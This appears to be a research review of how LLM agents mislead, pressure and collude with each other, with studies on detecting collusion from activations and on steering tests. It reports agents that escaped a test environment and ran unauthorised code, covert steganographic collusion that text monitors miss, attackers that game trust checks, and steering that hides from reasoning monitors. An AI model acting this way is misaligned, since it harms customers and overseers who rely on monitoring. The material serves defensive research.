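Models can also follow advice that they would rate as harmful if asked. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best online listing without falling for a scam, and picking the code change that fixes a security hole. GPT-5 advised them, under instructions either to help or to mislead. The prompt for the model doing the task described the advice only as an outside suggestion.

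Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks. The table shows their average success with advice, calculated from the reported changes.

| Adviser | No safeguard | Warning in the prompt | Vigilance harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 31% | 49% | 67% |
| Helpful | 91% | 76% | 74% |

In a separate version, the researchers asked the models to rate the recommended action from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal). Misleading advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can judge advice but fail because they trust it naively. But the models may have assessed the advice only because they were asked to rate it. Likewise, in a steering experiment, a peer that disagrees when asked may have formed no objection during the conversation.

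The warning told models that the advice could be helpful or manipulative, and to follow it only if they believed it was correct. It helped much less than the warning in Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, which almost stopped self-spreading ideas. This may be because misleading advice contains no telltale request to pass it on. On the coding tasks, the warning raised success by less than 1 percentage point.

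The vigilance harness splits the decision into three requests. One extracts the recommended action from the advice, another rates that action without seeing the advice, and a third chooses an action independently. If the independent choice differs from the recommendation, the agent follows the advice only when λ, its estimate of the adviser's usefulness, exceeds τ, an estimate of its own success rate without help.

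The settings that Robinson and colleagues chose make this difficult. If λ starts at 0.5, a first piece of advice with a positive rating v changes it to

$$\lambda = 0.5 + \frac{v^2}{4}$$

For a model with τ = 0.7, advice can override the model's own choice only if its rating exceeds 0.89. Helpful advice averaged only 0.54. The harness therefore protects the agent largely by making it ignore advice, which is why its success rate stays near 71% with either adviser.

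Robinson and colleagues also describe a real incident from July 2026, in which internal OpenAI models escaped a test environment and coordinated through a shared message board. One agent reasoned that they should not cause unauthorised damage. But when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the message as authorisation and ran the unauthorised code.

### Peers with a track record

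A peer's past answers could help an agent decide how much to trust it. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* using KAIROS, a simulated quiz contest with scripted peers. They first recorded each model's own answer to a question, then wrote peer answers that supported or opposed it. The prompt also included earlier rounds, in which the rate of peer agreement with the model was varied from 0% to 100%.

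Two of the four KAIROS measures separate rejecting errors from accepting corrections. Resistance R is the share of initially correct answers that the model keeps, and utility U is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects. If a model is right on a share c of the questions when it answers alone, contact with peers changes its accuracy by

$$\Delta = (1-c)\,U - c\,(1-R)$$

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 14B when peers opposed it with the right answer, or with the least plausible wrong one.

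| Earlier agreement with the model | Errors corrected when peers are right | Correct answers lost when peers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| 100% | 72.5% | 48.8% |

A history of agreement made the model slightly better at accepting corrections and far worse at rejecting errors. A steered agent could therefore gain influence by behaving normally at first. The experimenter can test this by switching on the steering vector only after several rounds.

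However, KAIROS does not quite test whether models can tell reliable peers from misleading ones, because its "trust" score records past agreement with the model. A peer that shared all of the model's mistakes would count as fully trusted. Song and colleagues also report that models usually lost more correct answers than they gained, but some loss of accuracy is to be expected from listening to the scripted peers, whose answers were right only about a third of the time.

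### Installing resistance in advance

An experimenter can make agents more or less receptive before the conversation starts. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told Qwen2.5-3B how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston, then measured the probability that the model would accept it too. This probability rose along an S-curve with the number of accepting peers, so the researchers could summarise each condition by its threshold, the number of peers at which acceptance became more likely than refusal.

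The threshold for accepting a plausible forecast was 3 agreeing peers out of ten when the prompt called them experts and 9.4 when it called them unreliable. Adding a belief about how much to rely on one's own knowledge instead of other people's could move an agent from accepting the forecast readily to refusing it even when all ten peers agreed. The result held for a second model, Mistral 7B, and for forecasts of commuting times.

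The S-curve suggests that one steered agent would have trouble convincing peers of anything they find implausible. In a fully connected group of six, each peer reads five agents, one of which is steered, equivalent to two out of ten. Mistral's threshold was 2.1 out of ten for a plausible forecast, 5.2 for a borderline one and 9.9 for an implausible one.

Banerjee and Moghaddas also simulated networks of 30 agents, with a model call for every decision. They gradually raised the share of permanent believers until the whole population accepted the forecast, then lowered it to zero, and everyone still believed the forecast. The gap between belief levels as the share rose and as it fell was widest for implausible forecasts, which needed the largest share of permanent believers to take hold.

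They conclude that a false consensus is harder to remove than to prevent. The result is narrower than that. The belief survived when its original supporters withdrew, but no agent argued against it or received new evidence, and each believer saw that its neighbours believed the same thing. A stronger test would add permanent disbelievers, or reveal the actual temperature, and measure how much opposition it takes to reverse the consensus. For steering experiments, the result is another reason to keep measuring after setting k to 0.

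### Giving unreliable agents less weight

A system can reduce the influence of particular agents instead of making peers resist everyone. In the system Abedini and colleagues built, a central operator checks each agent's answers to questions with known solutions, using only answers the agent gave before any discussion. The operator then attaches a trust score to the agent's messages and tells the other agents to follow high-scoring agents over the majority.

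In one version, each agent's score is the square of its accuracy on ten warm-up questions and never changes afterwards. A cheating attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and misleads its peers only afterwards. The table shows how often a planted agent led initially correct peers to switch to a wrong answer, averaged over the three network arrangements.

| Peers' model | No defence | Warm-up | Warm-up, cheating attacker | Warm-up and later checks, cheating attacker |
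|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The defence works well against an agent that always argues for wrong answers, since ten questions easily expose it. Against the cheating attacker, permanent scores are worse than no defence, because the system tells peers to trust the attacker. Rechecking agents on a random 20% of later questions undoes most of this damage, but three of the five models remain more vulnerable than without any defence.

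A steered agent could pass the warm-up without trying to cheat. Many of Raj's steering settings reduce accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests only slightly, so an agent steered towards risk-taking might score as well as its peers. The operator would then vouch for the agent even though the questions didn't test the trait that steering changed. Trust scores also require questions with known answers, which most matters of opinion don't have.

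Abedini and colleagues say that the defence preserves cooperation. Attack success rates cannot establish this, because they measure only how often peers abandon correct answers, not how often honest groups fail to correct mistakes. The defence probably does some harm to cooperation, because ten warm-up questions give a noisy estimate of an agent's accuracy. An honest agent that is right 80% of the time should get a score of 0.64, but it has a 12% chance of answering six or fewer of the questions correctly, which would lower its score to 0.36 or less. Its peers would then discount its good arguments for the rest of the run.

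### Resistance to correction

Agents that are hard to mislead may also be hard to correct. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a peer moves equally far towards a fixed agent whether that agent is right or wrong. In the earlier group of six, lowering ψ from 0.6 to 0.3 would cut the peers' movement from 0.23 to 0.08 in both cases. Banerjee and Moghaddas' most sceptical agents, which they call immune, also rejected plausible forecasts that all ten peers had accepted.

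Agreeableness can protect a group when most of its members are honest. In Abedini and colleagues' fully connected groups of GPT-5 mini agents, the planted agent misled 1–4% of initially correct peers prompted to be very agreeable and 8–28% of those prompted to be moderately agreeable. The very agreeable peers probably followed the honest majority. The pattern reversed when the planted agent was at the hub of a star network, where the others could hear only from it. There it misled 78–87% of very agreeable peers and 34–64% of moderately agreeable ones.

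Training can also change the trade-off between an agent's resistance to influence and its willingness to accept correction. Song and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correct answers lowered resistance by about 16 percentage points and raised utility by only 7 points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers improved utility while keeping resistance within a point of its original level.

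A steering experiment should test whether a defence makes agents resist right answers as well as wrong ones. One set of runs would steer an agent towards a wrong answer in a group that is mostly right, and the other would place an agent with the right answer in a group that is mostly wrong. If the defence equally reduces how far the peers move towards that agent's answer in both sets, it has made them less likely to change their answers but no better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

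## Collusion and its detection from inside the models

Collusion is coordination that benefits the participants at the expense of people they are supposed to serve. Two members of a hospital committee collude if they secretly agree to favour a donor's preferred patient. Competing sellers collude if they coordinate to keep prices high. The cooperation that spread in the Red-Black Game was different because it raised the two teams' combined score.

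*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, where agents discuss a joint strategy, from tacit collusion, where they arrive at one only by watching each other's actions. An agreement is explicit even if the agents hide it from everyone else. According to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), the major economies punish explicit collusion but largely allow tacit collusion, partly because people find it hard to sustain.

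### A market with two sellers

Most experiments on tacit collusion use a pricing game in which two sellers set their prices at the same time in every round. With the usual settings, the first seller's sales are

$$q_1 = \frac{100\,e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two prices, and each unit costs $1. If each seller chooses the best price given the other's, both charge $1.47 and earn $22.30 per round. A monopolist that owned both products would charge $1.93 and earn $33.75 on each. Researchers measure collusion by where the sellers' average profit π falls between these two levels:

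$$\text{profit gain} = \frac{\pi-22.30}{33.75-22.30}$$

A profit gain of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would. High prices are hard to sustain because each seller can profit by undercutting the other. If one seller charges $1.93, the other earns most in the short run by charging about $1.66, which earns it $41 and leaves the first seller with $20.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents play this game for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The researchers told the agents to seek the highest long-run profit, didn't mention collusion, and gave them no way to exchange messages. Prices still rose above the competitive level. Profits came close to the monopoly level when the prompt repeated that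 profit was important, and were lower when it mentioned that undercutting usually increases sales.

Some of the plans mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether such plans affected prices, the researchers returned to an early round, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and deleted its other notes. The agent's price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. The test is similar to steering one agent, except that the researchers edited its text instead of its activations. They recorded only the edited agent's next price, so the test does not show how its rival responded.

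Their data on normal play give a rough idea of the response. With the profit-focused prompt, an agent's price rose by 0.103 for each unit its rival's price had risen in the previous round, and by 0.484 for each unit its own had. If a steered rival kept its price one unit higher permanently, the agent's price would eventually rise by

$$\frac{0.103}{1-0.484}\approx 0.20$$

This is the pricing equivalent of ψ, which measures how strongly peers influence an agent's opinion. It is only 0.03 with the prompt that mentioned undercutting. Both figures come from correlations with wide margins of error.

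### What later studies found

The GPT-4 results are now mainly of historical interest, but Fish and colleagues report that they also hold for GPT-5.2. More recently, researchers have studied what makes tacit collusion stronger or weaker.

Similar agents seem to collude more easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical agents that valued future profits kept prices high, while differences between the agents generally weakened collusion. Differences in model size were an exception, because a 32-billion-parameter model could set a high price that a 14-billion-parameter model would follow. A steered agent might therefore disrupt collusion just by differing from its peers, whatever its vector represents. Steering with a random vector would test this.

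Telling agents not to collude has mixed results. It lowered prices by 29% in the same study. But in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a small DeepSeek-R1 model given this instruction raised its average price from $1.67 to $1.90, while the profit gain fell from 0.44 to 0.19. The agents became worse at pricing, which hurt both sellers and customers. Similar prompts worked better on GPT-5.4.

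Automatically improved prompts can also make tacit collusion steadier, including in markets the agents had not seen before, according to *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026). *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that whether high prices last depends on how sellers deploy their agents and which competitors they face. Checking a model and its prompt is therefore not enough to predict what it will do in a market.

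Reading the agents' reasoning isn't enough to detect collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model openly reported its intent to cooperate but misdescribed how it reached its decisions. The model that described its decisions most accurately also kept prices above the competitive level.

### Steering the sellers

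*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* also steered pricing agents while they played against each other. To build the steering vector, the researchers replayed ten games from every round and estimated how much each round changed the sellers' future profits. They then contrasted the model's reasoning at the 50 largest moves towards collusion with its reasoning at the 50 largest moves towards competition. They applied the vector only while the agents were writing.

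In a market with two sellers, the profit gain was 0.44 without steering. It fell to 0.01 at a steering strength of k = −50 and rose to 0.78 at k = 50. A model that read the agents' reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32–34% at every strength. Six other models also failed to detect the change. Steering can therefore change an agent's behaviour without leaving a recognisable sign in its written reasoning.

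Steering only some of the sellers still worked, though less well. This is close to the complete experiment, but the profit gain includes the steered sellers' own profits. Suppose a steered seller always charges $1.93 and its unsteered rival charges $1.66. The profit gain is then 0.73, almost as high as at k = 50, even though the rival is only maximizing its own short-run profit.

The experimenter should therefore record each unsteered seller's price. A rise from $1.47 to $1.66 is a real peer shift, but it is not evidence that collusion has spread. A price above $1.66 would be better evidence, because the seller would be giving up immediate profit.

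### Proposing, joining or breaking an agreement

A steered agent could propose collusion, join a scheme that others propose, or break an existing one. Breaking a scheme should be easiest for a single agent, because an agreement between two agents ends when either leaves, while a proposal succeeds only if the other agent accepts it.

The evidence also favours using steering to break collusion. Steering the sellers towards competition almost eliminated their extra profits, and in Among Us, the impostors lost more often when Herbster and colleagues steered both of them towards honesty. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested a related intervention in committees where some members had secret instructions to push the worse of two options. They removed from these members' activations a direction that a probe associated with collusion. The share of runs in which all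 the colluders voted for the worse option fell from 41% to 26%, while removing a random direction did not lower it. This result doesn't show whether the altered agents had less influence on the rest of the committee, because it measures only their own votes.

The same researchers tried to make agents join in by adding the direction to those that had been told to collude and had refused. These agents still didn't collude, even when the steering was strong enough to garble their text.

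No published study seems to have tested whether a steered agent will propose a secret agreement to unsteered peers and whether they will accept. An experimenter could give all agents a private channel and a motive to collude, but no instruction to do so. Comparing steered and unsteered runs would show how often the steered agent proposes an agreement, how often its peers accept, and whether they later act on the agreement.

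### Detecting collusion from activations

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) looks for collusion in the agents' activations because colluders can sound innocent. It defines a group as colluding if its members have communicated, even if only by observing each other's actions, and all take an action that harms others. The definition doesn't require them to intend harm.

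Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts, usually with two colluders and two honest agents:

- **Core** has 50 committee decisions in 17 fields, such as medicine and hiring. The colluders receive secret instructions and talk privately before the public discussion.
- **Transfer** has six other kinds of task, including reviewing code, recommending stocks and writing news.
- **Stego** is a blackjack game in which one colluder secretly passes information to the other in ordinary table talk.

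The researchers trained a probe on the Core runs in which the colluders had actually cooperated. It reads each agent's activations at the last token of its public message, at layers in the middle of the model. Training finds a direction d that best separates colluders from honest agents, and agent j's score is

$$s_j = z_j \cdot d$$

where z<sub>j</sub> is its activations after rescaling. The researchers then combined the agents' scores or activations in five ways. The simplest takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.0, 1.6, 0.1 and −0.3, the first method gives 2.0 and the second gives 1.8 − (−0.1) = 1.9. If only one agent stands out, with scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, they give 2 and 1, so the highest score is better suited to finding a single altered agent.

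The third method trains a classifier on summary features of the four scores, such as their range. The fourth trains one on all the agents' activations, sorted by score. The last measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other.

The table shows how well the five methods separated collusive from honest runs. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random collusive run scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

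| Model | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

No method was best everywhere. The blackjack results are impressive because the text contained so few signs of collusion. After seeing examples from the committee task, Claude Sonnet 5 caught only 11 of the 20 collusive blackjack games by reading the conversation.

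A method with a high AUROC can still miss most collusive runs when few false alarms are allowed. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs in Transfer. That figure is uncertain because, as Mohsin and Rahman point out, Transfer has at most 36 honest runs per model, so a 1% limit effectively allows no false alarms.

The probes were also less reliable when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one test, pairs of agents checked each other's work without enough information to verify it, and sometimes approved it anyway. The five methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these approvals may have been poor judgement rather than deliberate collusion.

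### The instruction or the decision?

In the main NARCBench tasks, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction. Rose and colleagues kept the instruction out of the final prompt that all agents received, but it remained in the colluders' system prompts, which also affect their activations. They also showed that a probe could not separate two random halves of the honest agents. That test can't rule out that the probe detects the instruction, since neither half had it.

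Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note that they had decided not to take part. A probe trained with NARCBench's method could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Adding refusers to the training data as honest examples seemed to solve the problem, but the improvement mostly disappeared when the model reprocessed the same public messages without the instruction and private messages in its context.

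They then trained a second probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and could decide freely whether to collude. This probe cannot identify the agents that colluded by their instructions, because the agents that refused had the same ones. The table compares the two probes.

| AUROC for separating | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders from refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
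| Colluders from refusers, instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that freely joined from agents that refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The second row may understate what the probes can detect, since contexts with the instruction removed differ from those in training. The first probe kept more of its accuracy, at 0.75–0.80, in a code-review task and with two larger models. But another result also suggests that it mainly detects the instruction. With false alarms limited to 1%, it flagged 59% of runs in which the colluders had the instruction but never acted on it.

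The decision to collude seems to leave a trace in the activations, but the probe does not yet detect it reliably. The best version of the probe caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false positive rate. Many of its errors involved agents that had privately agreed to cooperate honestly.

NARCBench scores a committee after it has voted, when collusion can be much easier to detect. In Mohsin and Rahman's data, simply checking whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option gave an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote but detected nothing before it. The probes had an advantage over monitors that read the discussion, because in 57% of attempts no colluder publicly argued for that option before the vote.

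In the test closest to steering, no agent received an instruction. The researchers fine-tuned some agents on the replies of earlier colluders and others on the replies of honest agents. The probe trained with refusers separated the two groups almost perfectly (0.995), and the probe trained on free choices scored 0.93. The probes can therefore respond to something other than an instruction, which could be a collusive goal or just a style picked up from the fine-tuning replies.

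The usual alarm thresholds did not carry over to these agents. The first probe flagged every group with a collusive goal, but also 21–28% of the honest groups. The second gave no false alarms but found only 14% of the collusive groups.

### Why a steered agent is a useful test

Testing a steered agent would further distinguish these explanations, because it has no collusion instruction in its context and its parameters are unchanged. If steering makes it collude and a probe gives it a high score, neither an instruction nor a trace of fine-tuning can explain the score.

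It could, however, be responding to the steering vector itself. Let u be the vector in the probe's rescaled units. If the experimenter adds it at the layer the probe reads, the agent's score becomes

$$s' = s + k\,(u\cdot d)$$

If the steering vector u has length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with the probe direction d, each unit of steering strength k raises the probe's score by 1, even if the agent writes the same message and casts the same vote. Adding the vector at an earlier layer can have a similar effect, since later layers may carry part of it forward. A probe can therefore detect the added vector without detecting any collusion, just as a model can sometimes report that a vector was added.

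Steering with a random vector would not be a sufficient control. In a space with thousands of activations, a random vector has almost no overlap with d, so it would hardly change the score. A vector for selfishness or secrecy might overlap with d much more.

A better control is to have an unsteered copy of the model process the steered agent's saved messages, and apply the probe to that copy. If the score stays high, the text is enough to produce it. If the score drops, it depended on the vector or on some other internal change that does not show in the text. The experimenter can also remove the part of the vector that points along d before steering:

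$$u' = u - (u\cdot d)\,d$$

If the probe reads the layer where u' is added, adding u' leaves the score unchanged, so any rise must come from what the agent has already written or read. The experimenter would then need to check that the weaker vector still makes the agent collude.

Another test is to steer two agents that cannot communicate or observe each other. They cannot collude under Rose and colleagues' definition, so if the detector flags them, it is detecting a disposition or the steering vector rather than an agreement. The method that compares agents' activations is especially prone to such false alarms. In a group of four, one steered agent belongs to three of the six pairs, so the vector could change the average similarity even if the other agents behave normally.

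The unsteered peers avoid this problem because the vector is never added to their activations. If their scores rise compared with matched unsteered runs, the cause must be something they read or did. But just reading a proposal to collude might raise a peer's score, as the instruction did for Mohsin and Rahman's refusers. The experimenter should therefore compare peers that accept the steered agent's proposal with peers that read the same proposal and reject it.
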